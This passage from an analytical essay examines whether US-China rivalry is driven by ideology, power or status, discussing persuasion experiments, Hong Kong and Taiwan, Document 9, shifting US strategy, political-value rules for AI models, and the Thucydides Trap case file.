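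Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2023), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, tested that assumption in 19 countries on six continents. According to *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, the researchers randomly assigned 6,276 people to one of four groups. The first group watched two Chinese government videos, one about China's political system and one about its economy. The second watched two American government videos on the same subjects, the third watched one video from each country, and the fourth, a control group, watched nature films. Everyone then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American style of political system in their own country.

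Of those who had watched the Chinese videos, 54 per cent chose the Chinese system, compared with 16 per cent of the control group. The videos convinced people that China's government was competent and responsive and delivered growth, but not that China was democratic. The effect was especially strong in Africa and Latin America.

These numbers overstate how far people moved. The published version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), reports that respondents went, on average, from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Anyone who made that small move counts fully towards the 54 per cent. The comparison with American messaging, which raised support for the American system by only 8 percentage points, is also a little unfair. Since 84 per cent of the control group already preferred that system, the American videos could add at most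 16 points, and they added half of that. Respondents also answered right after watching videos that the survey had shown them. Outside a survey, people have to choose to watch, and later work by Mattingly and others found that the people whom CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose it.

A newer experiment let four in five participants skip videos they didn't want to watch. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained Chinese state media, others contained videos by independent creators who praise China, and the rest had neither. The creators' videos improved opinions of China, including its political system. State media worsened opinions, especially clips that showed Chinese officials attacking American policy or displayed Chinese power. Neither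 kind of video changed how many people signed a petition condemning the killings around Tiananmen Square, and nobody knows how long the changes in opinion last.

So the 19-country result doesn't hold for Americans watching short clips. This may be because the Americans had heard years of criticism of China, or because the earlier experiment used reports that praised Chinese government while the later one included a good deal of scolding. The most persuasive creators in the TikTok experiment showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure.

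It is also unclear how much of the creators' work is a Chinese government effort. Incerti and colleagues identified 204 such accounts by what they posted but did not establish who was paying them. They estimated that the typical account earned between $400 and $800 a month from these videos. Some creators may have official help, but others probably cover subjects like high-speed trains just because the videos get views.

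The experiments suggest that China's message can appeal to people who have no interest in Marxism, which differs from the Soviet case and works in Beijing's favour. But a government can promote its competence mainly to improve its reputation, and a viewer in Nigeria can want a government that builds railways as quickly as China's without joining a political movement.

### Votes at the United Nations

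Voting in the UN General Assembly gives a rough idea of how far apart two governments stand on world affairs. Counts of how often they vote the same way are hard to compare across years because the agenda changes. A session with many resolutions on Israel will make the United States look more isolated even if no government has changed its views. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten used resolutions that return in nearly identical wording to link one year to the next, which let them place every country on a single scale and follow its movement over time.

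On that scale, the Soviet Union was near the opposite end from the United States for much of the Cold War, then moved sharply towards the West as the Cold War ended. China has generally voted with the large group of developing countries, so it is far from the United States, but not as far as the Soviet Union was in the early 1980s.

These votes are weak evidence about ideology. Most of the resolutions deal with issues such as disarmament, decolonisation and the Palestinians, and hardly any concern how a country should govern itself. The gap between US and Chinese votes can also widen because Washington moves away from everyone else. Which countries vote with each power is better evidence. Moscow had installed governments in eastern Europe that voted with it almost automatically. China is often in the majority, but the states that vote with it include democracies and monarchies, which reached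 their positions for their own reasons.

### Hong Kong and Taiwan

Beijing does impose its political system where it claims sovereignty. Before Britain handed Hong Kong back in 1997, China promised that the territory would keep its own system for fifty years. Hong Kong had never been a full democracy, but it had independent courts, a free press and an opposition that won elections. After the mass protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The following year it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and began vetting candidates for loyalty. McFaul calls the crackdown the closest approximation to a Soviet-style imposition of communism, though he adds that Hong Kong's legal status complicates the comparison. Every government, including the American one, recognises Hong Kong as part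 of China.

Taiwan is the harder case because the People's Republic has never governed the island, whose 23 million people have elected their own president since 1996. Beijing's standing offer is "one country, two systems", the formula it used for Hong Kong. In its 1993 and 2000 policy papers, Beijing promised not to station troops or administrators on Taiwan after unification, but it left that promise out of the August 2022 paper. If China took the island on those terms, a one-party state would gain authority over a working democracy, and calling this unification rather than the export of a political system would make little difference to the Taiwanese.

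Neither Hong Kong nor Taiwan shows that Beijing wants to spread its political system to Vietnam or Kenya. Chinese leaders justify their policy toward both on historical and territorial grounds, and they have never claimed that Taiwan must be communist because every country must. But Hong Kong shows that the party's promise to tolerate another system is unreliable once the party thinks that system threatens its control. This exception applies only to places China claims, so it would widen if China claimed more territory.

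### A world safe for one party

In a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued that China's leaders want a world in which their own rule is secure and respected. Their efforts to achieve this also help other autocrats, but in her account they are not trying to create more autocracies. In the Brookings debate, she and Eun A Jo say they think Beijing cares more about whether a developing country accepts its position on Taiwan than about whether the country is democratic, capitalist or Marxist-Leninist. They also note that a shared communist heritage has not made Vietnam any fonder of China.

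Hass, in *Is the Cold War coming back?*, takes much the same view and adds that Beijing cares about foreign opinion because praise from abroad helps to justify the party's rule at home. He doubts that China's model could spread, since even Taiwan and Singapore, which have ethnically Chinese majorities, don't find it appealing. He worries more about specific Chinese actions, such as cheap loans that let the leaders of badly governed countries like Venezuela and Zimbabwe avoid other lenders' conditions. Patricia Kim, also at Brookings, calls the ideological challenge from China much subtler than the one from the Soviet Union or from China under Mao. China will do business with any kind of government, and that message is popular in the developing world.

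Other specialists see a larger ambition. Daniel Tobin, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argued in *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate on Beijing's Ambitions* (2020) that the party meant what it said in its 2017 congress report. He thinks the party intends China to lead the world by the middle of the century and wants this to vindicate socialism. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who speaks Chinese, describes Xi's outlook as "Marxist nationalism" in *On Xi Jinping* (2024). He thinks Xi's belief in the laws of history makes him more willing to take risks to change the international order.

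Weiss and Jo argue that much of this language is "ideological bluster", meaning vague appeals to principle with little action behind them. Xi talks about Marxism, but his party still stresses the importance of markets and private entrepreneurs. They think he is mostly trying to keep party members loyal. Rudd takes the opposite view of the same material, because he thinks what a Leninist party teaches its own members is the best available guide to what it will do. Speeches alone can't settle the disagreement. But China has done little to export its system, so Rudd's reading has little to explain on that narrower question. McFaul, writing in 2020, found no case in which China had armed insurgents against a democratic government or coerced a country into adopting its economic institutions. He judged the evidence that Beijing exports autocracy in general, rather than communism, to be more compelling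 but "still mixed".

Nadège Rolland, a French specialist on Chinese strategy, gives the account of China's larger ambition that best fits the evidence. In *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), she argues that Beijing wants a loose and partial hegemony over much of the developing world, in which Western influence and liberal ideas would fade. China would expect deference from these countries but would not govern them directly or require them to share its ideology. Much of this is compatible with what Weiss and Kim say about conversion. Rolland differs from them on how large a sphere of deference China's leaders want, which is a question about power and rank as much as about political systems.

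In the exchange published by Weiss and colleagues, Matthew Turpin objects that the distinction between protecting the regime at home and changing the world abroad does not hold in practice. In his view, the international system was built to favour liberal government, so a party that wants to be safe from liberal ideas has to remake the system, and as its power grows it notices threats further away. If he is right, a purely defensive motive would not limit how far the party tries to change the world abroad.

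Beijing's response to criticism gives some support for this. In November 2020, while China was restricting Australian exports, its embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances. These included investment rules and the ban on Huawei, but also hostile reporting in the Australian media and government funding for a think tank that published critical research. Beijing wanted a democracy to discuss China less freely, but it did not ask Australia to stop holding elections. This was interference to protect the regime's security, which is far short of installing its political system abroad.

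### Is non-interference a universal doctrine?

China claims that every state has the right to choose its own political system and that no other state may judge the choice. Because this claim covers all countries, it is in one sense as universal as Lenin's or Truman's claims. It is also hard to reconcile with the line in China Daily that no value should be above others, because the rule against imposing values is itself a value that Beijing places above the rest.

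But Xi's doctrine is a universalist ideology only at the level of diplomacy. It is a rule about how governments should treat one another, and it leaves open how any of them should be organised. Lenin and Truman each had an answer for how Greece should be governed, while under Xi's doctrine that is up to whoever governs Greece.

The doctrine isn't neutral, however. Although it protects all governments equally, it most benefits those with the most to hide. In a democracy, "the country's own choice" can mean what the voters chose and may later reverse. In an autocracy it means what the government decided, and the doctrine denies people who disagree the right to appeal to anyone outside. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council rejected a proposal only to debate a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and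 other Muslims. The vote was 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia and Senegal, which hold competitive elections, voted with China, and India and Brazil abstained. Many governments that don't want to copy China share its dislike of being lectured, often because of their own experience of colonial rule or Western intervention.

How Beijing responds when a friendly autocrat is about to fall helps show whether it is defending autocracy as a cause or only invoking sovereignty to protect itself. The Soviet Union sent tanks to Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968 to keep communist parties in power. China joined Russia in vetoing several Security Council resolutions on Syria, and Xi received Bashar al-Assad in 2023 and announced a "strategic partnership" with him. But when rebels drove Assad out in December 2024, China did nothing to save him. Beijing seems to have treated his fall as an ordinary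 change of government, not as the defeat it would have been for a power committed to autocracy everywhere.

This still leaves a conflict with the United States, because American governments have for decades claimed a right to criticise, sanction and sometimes overthrow regimes for how they treat their people. But the conflict is over whether outsiders may interfere, so Washington can reduce it by interfering less. The second Trump administration has partly done this by cutting most of the agencies and grants that the United States used to promote democracy abroad. That may reassure Beijing if the party mainly fears American interference, but is less likely to if it fears the example of American democracy.

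## Does each government see the other's political system as a threat?

Two governments can be ideological rivals even if neither tries to influence third countries, because each may fear how the other's political system will affect its own citizens' views. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, could stop funding party schools in Africa and still worry about what Chinese citizens think when they watch an American election. Mark Haas, an American political scientist, has developed the fullest theory of how such fears arise.

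### Ideological distance

In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), Haas argues that leaders judge foreign powers partly by ideological distance, which is how much the two sides' leaders differ in the institutions and values they want for their own countries. The greater the distance, the more dangerous each side looks to the other, and Haas thinks this effect is separate from that of military power. He measures the distance between decision-makers, so a new leader can change it even if neither political system changes.

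*Political Worldviews in International Relations* (2022), a chapter that Haas wrote with Henry Nau, explains how ideological distance makes governments feel threatened. One mechanism is what Haas and Nau call a demonstration effect. When a rival system succeeds abroad, people at home may start to want it, so their rulers have reason to fear it even if the rival government does nothing. Rulers who are already weak at home fear it most. After 1815 the monarchs of Europe's great powers worried more about liberal revolts in small Naples than about one another's armies. In 2011 Saudi Arabia sent troops to help the king of Bahrain put down protests, because a successful revolution there might have encouraged Saudis to try one.

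Leaders with different ideologies also misread each other's signals. In the 1930s Stalin wanted an alliance with Britain and France against Germany, and signaled this by telling Western communist parties to support rearmament. British and French conservatives thought this was a subtler kind of subversion. Stalin made a similar mistake in 1941, when he dismissed accurate British warnings of a German attack as a trick to drag him into the war.

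The remaining mechanism is the expectation of conflict. Leaders who think a clash is inevitable discount good behaviour in the meantime. Lenin cooperated with Germany in the early 1920s but predicted that the Germans would be his worst enemies once the two countries' aims diverged. Soviet leaders also tried to start a revolution in Germany, although they had much to gain from good relations.

Haas and Nau's most interesting evidence comes from the last years of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev made repeated foreign policy concessions from 1985, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. On the eve of the signing, George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, still saw no sign that the struggle was ending. American leaders changed their minds in 1988, when Gorbachev proposed contested elections, independent courts and protection for free speech inside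 the Soviet Union. A realist can answer that the Soviet Union was also running out of money by then, so American leaders had more than one reason to feel less threatened. The 1930s offer a cleaner test, because British conservatives and socialists faced the same German army. Most conservatives still opposed an alliance with Moscow, while most socialists wanted one.

Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the ideological distance between him and Mao was enormous. Nixon told Mao that a country's internal philosophy mattered less than its policy towards the rest of the world. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, explains such cases by adding regime vulnerability, meaning how easily a country's own politics could shift towards the rival ideology. Neither Mao nor Nixon had much to fear from supporters of the other's ideology at home. The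 addition makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since outsiders can rarely measure how vulnerable a government feels, although documents provide some evidence in China's case.

### What Xi learned from the Soviet collapse

On 5 January 2013, seven weeks after he became party leader, Xi Jinping spoke behind closed doors to the party's new Central Committee. The party journal Qiushi printed a long version of the speech six years later, which Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) translates into English. Xi named ideology as an important reason for the Soviet Union's collapse. He argued that once the Soviets had repudiated Lenin and Stalin, party organisations stopped functioning and the party lost control of the army. He also gave economics some weight, since he thought China might have faced the same crisis without Deng Xiaoping's reforms. But he told his colleagues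 that they could not use the years of reform to condemn the years under Mao, because, he said, hostile forces at home and abroad were blackening the party's history to incite people to overthrow the party.

Three months later the party's General Office sent officials a confidential notice on the state of ideology. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) translates it. The drafters listed seven false trends:

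1. Western constitutional democracy
2. "universal values"
3. civil society
4. neoliberal economics
5. Western ideas of journalism
6. "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the party's past
7. doubts about reform and about whether China is still socialist

They accused Western embassies, media and non-governmental organisations of cultivating "anti-government forces" inside China. They also warned of "Color Revolutions", popular uprisings like those that had toppled governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The notice even listed petitions asking officials to disclose their assets as part of Western infiltration.

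In 2013 ChinaFile's editors weren't sure whether the notice expressed the view of the whole leadership or of one faction. Later events make it more likely that it expressed the view of the whole leadership. In 2015 a Beijing court jailed the journalist Gao Yu, then 71, for leaking it, and in 2016 China passed a law putting foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision. In *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023), ChinaFile wrote that the notice had foreshadowed the tone of Xi's rule.

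The notice mainly threatened Chinese lawyers, journalists and academics. The party primarily feared its own citizens, and it feared the United States as the source of their ideas and some of their money. This is close to Haas's demonstration effect, except that the drafters also thought foreign governments were deliberately promoting these ideas in China.

### Did the party misunderstand American engagement?

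Matthew Turpin argues that the party saw infiltration where Americans meant reassurance, but this is in tension with his own description of engagement as a strategy of helping China develop so that political liberalisation could follow. American presidents said much the same in public. In March 2000 Bill Clinton promoted China's entry to the World Trade Organization by promising that China would import economic freedom, one of democracy's "most cherished values", along with American goods. The party would lose its monopoly on power if the strategy worked. So its leaders understood the American hope well enough, though they may have exaggerated how much planning lay behind it.

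Turpin's main evidence is Xi's speech of January 2013, in which Xi told the party to prepare for a long period of both cooperation and conflict with the capitalist countries. Turpin reads this as the outline of a strategy for winning a cold war. Patricia Kim, replying to him at Brookings, reads the speech as an appeal to discouraged officials to keep faith in the party. She points out that Xi expected the consolidation of socialism to take "tens of generations", which is longer than the time since Confucius. Xi also told the party to learn from capitalism, to be realistic about the West's advantages and above all to run China well. The speech therefore supports Kim's view that Xi was in no hurry, though it also supports Turpin's view that he was frightened.

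The line that Americans quote most from the speech is probably a mistranslation. In Palladium's translation, Xi looks forward to a future in which China will "have the dominant position". The State Department's policy planners used that wording in November 2020 as evidence that China seeks global hegemony, and Turpin relies on it too. In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston explains that the Chinese words are a list of slogans: win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future. Officials use them when discussing high technology in Hunan province and the development of the city of Hohhot. Johnston found the phrase 24 times on the website of the school that trains senior party members, mostly as encouragement of this kind. He concludes that the sentence isn't evidence that China wants to dominate, but he doesn't claim that China has no such wish.

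Joseph Nye agrees with Turpin that the party fears liberalisation, as the Soviet elite did. He denies that this makes either country an existential threat to the other, because neither can invade the other or force it to change its system. His argument is good on military threats but weaker on ideological ones, because the party fears that Chinese people will want a different system, and they can see from Taiwan that a Chinese society can manage without the party.

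The most important disagreement for policy is over whether the party's fear is constant. Turpin thinks no American reassurance can relieve it. Jessica Chen Weiss and Eun A Jo reply that the party's insecurity has risen and fallen over time, and mostly concerns its hold on power and its territorial claims. Student numbers support Weiss and Jo. More than 370,000 Chinese were studying at American universities in the academic year 2019–20, seven years after Xi's speech. A leadership that regarded every contact with American life as a threat to its survival would have kept them at home, so it evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk.

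Kevin Rudd argues in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Marxism-Leninism leads Xi to see the United States as in inevitable decline. Xi can expect capitalism to fail eventually and still fear that it will outlast his party.

### From Pence to Biden

American officials came to talk about China in similar terms. In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence accused Beijing of interfering in American politics and said the hope that China would become freer had gone unfulfilled. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further in a July 2020 speech at Nixon's presidential library. He called Xi a true believer in a bankrupt totalitarian ideology and warned that communist China would change the free world if the free world didn't change it. An official in Beijing who had believed the 2013 notice would have taken these speeches as confirmation.

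Pence and Pompeo could have focused on military and economic competition instead. In *US foreign policy elites and the great rejuvenation*, Winkler and Jerdén (2023) ask why American elites mostly chose to present China as an ideological threat when a geopolitical one was just as plausible, and they look for the answer in rhetoric. An analysis by the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, offers the simpler explanation that both governments find ideological struggle useful for rallying people at home.

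Democrats used the same language. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who both later worked in Joe Biden's White House, wrote in 2019 that China might turn out to be a stronger ideological challenge than the Soviet Union. In The Marathon Initiative's *The Ideology Delusion* (2020), Elbridge Colby and Robert Kaplan quoted that claim and argued that it was a bipartisan mistake because the competition was not about doctrine.

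President Biden described the age as a contest between democracies and autocracies, and in December 2021 he held a Summit for Democracy with Taiwan among the guests. In an interview with The China Project, Thomas Pepinsky and Jessica Chen Weiss explained why they thought it was unwise to put ideology first. Kim, Raswant and Wilkins argue in *Threat Perception Variation in the Indo-Pacific* that extending the rivalry to ideology made it harder for Washington to build a regional order. Some of the partners it wanted, such as Vietnam, are not democracies.

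Biden was more careful in private. According to the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi in Bali in November 2022, he assured Xi that the United States did not seek to change China's system. This differed from what Beijing heard in American speeches, and Haas would expect leaders who already anticipated conflict to believe the speeches.

### The change under Trump

Donald Trump's second administration dropped the ideological language about China. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) describes the president's foreign policy as "not grounded in traditional, political ideology" and promises good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. The consultancy Trivium China concludes in a note, *Washington reframes competition with China in latest national security strategy* (2025), that Washington now treats the rivalry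 as an economic and technological contest instead of a clash of political systems. Trivium also says the new American commitment to non-interference resembles Beijing's.

The Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a defence strategy that promised deterrence "through strength, not confrontation", as Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) reported. Colby, by then the Pentagon's policy chief, oversaw it. In it, the Pentagon said America had no wish to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and that American interests did not require "regime change or existential struggle". According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, American officials had privately given Chinese counterparts such assurances before, but recent public strategies had not included them.

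The administration still presses a political creed on other countries, but its targets have changed. In the same 2025 strategy, it promises to oppose "elite-driven, anti-democratic restrictions on core liberties" in Europe and the English-speaking countries, especially among allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the main enemies of freedom in this account are now the European Union and some traditional allies rather than autocracies. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the strategy "startlingly ideological" because it carries the president's domestic causes into foreign policy. In Haas's terms, the distance that bothers this White House most is between Trump and liberal governments in Europe. His theory allows for that because it concerns leaders and their beliefs rather than constitutions.

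The Trump administration changed policy as well as rhetoric. In 2025 it abolished the aid agency USAID and moved what remained into the State Department. It withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which funds civic groups abroad, until the endowment sued. It also cut off funds for the government's foreign broadcasters, and Radio Free Asia, which reported in Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur, suspended its news operations that October. The Chinese Communist Party had accused organisations like these of infiltration in 2013. A later president would need years to rebuild them.

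### Has Washington changed its mind, or only its president?

Congress has kept more of the old view. The House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 in January 2023 to set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its first chairman, the Republican Mike Gallagher, opened its first hearing by calling the rivalry an "existential struggle" over what life will look like in this century. The Pentagon disowned the phrase "existential struggle" three years later. Congress also kept $315 million for the National Endowment for Democracy in the 2026 budget. Outside government, RealClearWire's *Trump National Security Strategy Mirrors Trump World* (2025) reports that the new strategy baffled people on both the right and the left who still held the view of the Chinese Communist Party in Trump's 2017 strategy.

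American public opinion towards China has softened. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 33 per cent of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42 per cent a year before. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey the same year, 53 per cent favoured friendly cooperation with China, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Lin and Ralston (2026) ask whether there is an American consensus on the Chinese threat, and think strategists should find out who feels threatened, and by how much, before basing policy on it.

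Such polls rarely show why people dislike China, but some evidence suggests that its political system matters to them. *"Red China" and the "Yellow Peril"* (Gries, 2014) analysed a 2011 national survey and found that conservatives felt much cooler towards China than liberals did. Prejudice against Asian countries in general explained part of the gap, and hostility to communism explained more. Four survey experiments in *The Ideological Peace* similarly found that people feel less threatened by a foreign country that shares their left-wing or right-wing views, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against it. A politician who wanted to revive the ideological argument would still find support, particularly among Trump's own voters.

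According to a Brookings commentary on the 2025 strategy, it is hard to imagine any later administration returning to the slogan of "democracy against autocracy". The slogan may not return, but one election would be enough to revive it, and Chinese leaders know that a president cannot bind his successor. The softer language has come from the president and his appointees, while Congress's hostility to communist rule predates him and has so far persisted.

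### Political values in AI models

Both governments also worry about the political values in AI systems that answer questions for millions of people. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that serves only users abroad is exempt.

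In February 2024, a Chinese government committee issued a technical standard for testing which questions an AI model refuses to answer. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They must also keep 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A chatbot that refused every question about politics would therefore fail. The authorities want chatbots to discuss politics in an acceptable way, as they want newspapers to do.

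The purpose is defensive, but Chinese companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download, which could spread the values abroad. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. When it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. This pattern fits a developer satisfying a censor at home better than a government trying to convert foreigners, which would have censored the foreign-language answers more heavily.

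The US government, which CAISI is part of, also makes political demands of AI models. The plan directs federal agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias", and an executive order issued the same day gives diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of such bias. This policy is much narrower than China's, because it covers only what the government buys, not what the public may use. But the plan also calls for international AI rules that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The White House published it only four months before disclaiming ideology in its national security strategy, which suggests that the older view of China survived inside the administration, at least in AI policy.

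Some American AI developers still hold this view too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, has made the case at greater length. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and denying or delaying its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would then use that lead to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei applied this argument to China, which he said could not match the United States and its allies without millions of advanced chips.

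In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei points out that dictators today depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove this check. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most worrying case because it combines advanced AI with one-party rule and an existing surveillance state. This argument would hold even if Xi had no ambitions beyond China's borders, because the first victims would be Chinese.

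The same reasoning applies to an elected government that wants to stay in power, as Amodei accepts. He would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that made them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he thinks AI companies could abuse it too. His proposal therefore relies on American courts, voters and officials to restrain whoever holds the lead. His company, Anthropic, also competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them. American developers have not applied the democratic principle consistently either. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, and in July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf.

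A harder problem is that Chinese leaders may see the plan as a threat to their rule. Amodei hoped in 2024 that it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep their advantage permanently. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up, and Xi has spent his years in office trying to prevent his own party from losing power too. If Haas is right, Chinese leaders will see an American lead in AI as a means of ending the party's rule, even if Washington wants that lead only for safety or profit.

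## If it is not mainly ideology, what are the two countries competing for?

Beijing does little to install its political system in other countries, and the White House has stopped describing the rivalry as a clash of systems. In *The Ideology Trap*, Jo and Weiss (2026) argue that the ideological comparison with the Cold War is misplaced. Yet Washington and Beijing still treat each other as their main competitor.

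The usual alternatives to ideology are power and status, and what would calm the rivalry depends on which matters more. States competing for power will keep competing whatever they say to each other, because each is watching what the other can do. If the quarrel is largely about status, recognition might ease it without either side giving up much. Both governments want to lead in AI for the sake of power and status, so technology isn't quite a separate explanation.

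### The argument from power

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is a structural realist like Kenneth Waltz, but more pessimistic. Waltz thought states want enough power to be safe, while Mearsheimer thinks they never know how much is enough. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), he starts from Waltz's premise that no higher authority protects states, and adds that no state can be certain what a well-armed rival intends. He concludes that a state is safest if it dominates its own region and stops any other great power from dominating another region.

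The United States achieved the first of these aims by about 1900. It then helped defeat or contain four powers that might have dominated Europe or Asia: imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer thinks China is now imitating the Americans. It wants to be the strongest state in Asia, to have a navy that can protect its oil supplies from the Persian Gulf, and to lead in advanced technology. He believes its leaders would want all this "even if it were a democracy".

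Mearsheimer also thinks China is a bigger problem than the Soviet Union was. At its height in the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had slightly more people than the United States and was almost 60 per cent as wealthy. When he wrote, China had four times as many people as the United States and was about 70 per cent as wealthy. If Chinese income per head reached half the American level by 2050, China's economy would be 1.8 times the size of America's. He still held the structural view in a 2026 article, summarised in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* in India's World.

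American policy from 1991 to 2017 fits this theory poorly. Four administrations helped China grow when, by Mearsheimer's logic, they should have slowed it down. He blames their belief that trade would make China democratic, and suggests that this may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. But if a mistaken belief could shape the policy of the world's strongest state for a quarter of a century, the distribution of power doesn't determine policy very tightly. Mearsheimer could fairly answer that the mistake posed little danger while China was weak, and that Washington corrected it once China was strong. That would make his theory a guide to policy over the long run, with governments having plenty of choice in the meantime.

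In *The Ideology Delusion*, Elbridge Colby and Robert Kaplan argue that China wants a trading area in Asia that suits its own companies. American firms would then lose ground in the world's largest market, and Beijing could use access to that market to pressure Washington. Colby and Kaplan accept that Chinese leaders think in partly ideological terms. But they believe that China's size would alarm Americans whatever its form of government, and that the United States can live with Communist Party rule in China as long as Beijing respects American and allied interests.

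Asia Society's *Ideological Competition With China Is Inevitable* finds a contradiction in this position. Realists want to keep ideology out of the rivalry, but they rarely suggest that the United States stop promoting human rights and democracy, which Beijing regards as ideological. This objection was stronger before the second Trump administration cut most of the agencies that promoted them. The military and economic competition has continued since, as realists would expect.

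### Sixteen rising powers

Mearsheimer expects great powers to compete at all times. In power-transition theory, competition is particularly dangerous when a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one. A. F. K. Organski, who introduced the theory in *World Politics* (1958), thought the challenger also had to be dissatisfied with the existing order.

Graham Allison of Harvard made the idea famous as the "Thucydides Trap". The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. Allison's team looked for cases since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen, twelve of which ended in war. The exceptions are Spain and Portugal in the 1490s, the United States and Britain around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe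 since 1990.

Allison's team took the sixteen cases from standard histories and counted any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year as a war. In the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they say they tried to include "the entire universe of cases", which would avoid selection bias. But they also admit that there is no agreed measure of national power, and without one nobody can check that the list is complete. Historians probably also pay more attention to rivalries that ended in war, so a search of their books is likely to miss some that ended peacefully. Japan's economic challenge to the United States in the 1980s, for example, is not among the sixteen.

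Students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project also objected that Allison's team had not formally defined "rising" and "ruling", and that war is a crude outcome to measure because relations between two countries can become very bad without it. The cases overlap too, since the Hapsburgs appear in three of them and the Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars.

Both cases that began after 1945 ended without war. Two cases can't prove much, but nuclear weapons are a plausible reason why the earlier record is a poor guide. Twelve in sixteen is therefore not the probability of a war between the United States and China. Allison meant his book as a warning, and the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap* describes its aim as "not to predict the future but to prevent it".

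It is also unclear whether China is still catching up. Brookings' *An America adrift risks falling behind China* argues that calling China a rising power is obsolete because it is already a great power. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell relative to America's, from about three-quarters of its size in 2021 to under two-thirds in 2024. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it has been larger than America's for about a decade. The dangerous moment has passed, is still to come, or may never come, depending on the measure.

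### Rank and recognition

In May 2026 Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Beijing and asked whether their two countries could avoid the Thucydides Trap. By asking, Xi also presented China as the only peer of the United States.

A positional good is something that one side can gain only if another loses it. Suppose two countries score 10 and 8 on a scale of technological capability, and both double their scores to 20 and 16. If the technology cures diseases, people in both countries are better off. But the ranking hasn't changed despite both countries' efforts, and the second country can move up only if the first moves down. Negotiators can divide territory or export quotas, but they can't give both countries sole possession of first place. Even in a tie, the old leader would lose its lead.

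Wang (2018), in *The Political Logic of Status Competition*, treats status as a good of this kind and adds that, in theory, it is indivisible. A state has to claim a rank or give up the claim, so a leader who has claimed one publicly finds it hard to back down. Wang also argues that status can be useful, because a state that others defer to is safer and its leader gains prestige at home. This makes the status account harder to test, since a new aircraft carrier could be meant for status or for security.

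The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko base their account on social identity theory, a psychological theory about how groups seek a positive and distinctive identity. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Quest for Status*, a review of their 2019 book, sets out the three strategies they describe:

- **Social mobility** means copying the leading group in order to join it. China's acceptance of the World Trade Organization's rules in 2001 is an example.
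- **Social competition** means trying to equal or beat the leaders on their own ground, for instance in military strength.
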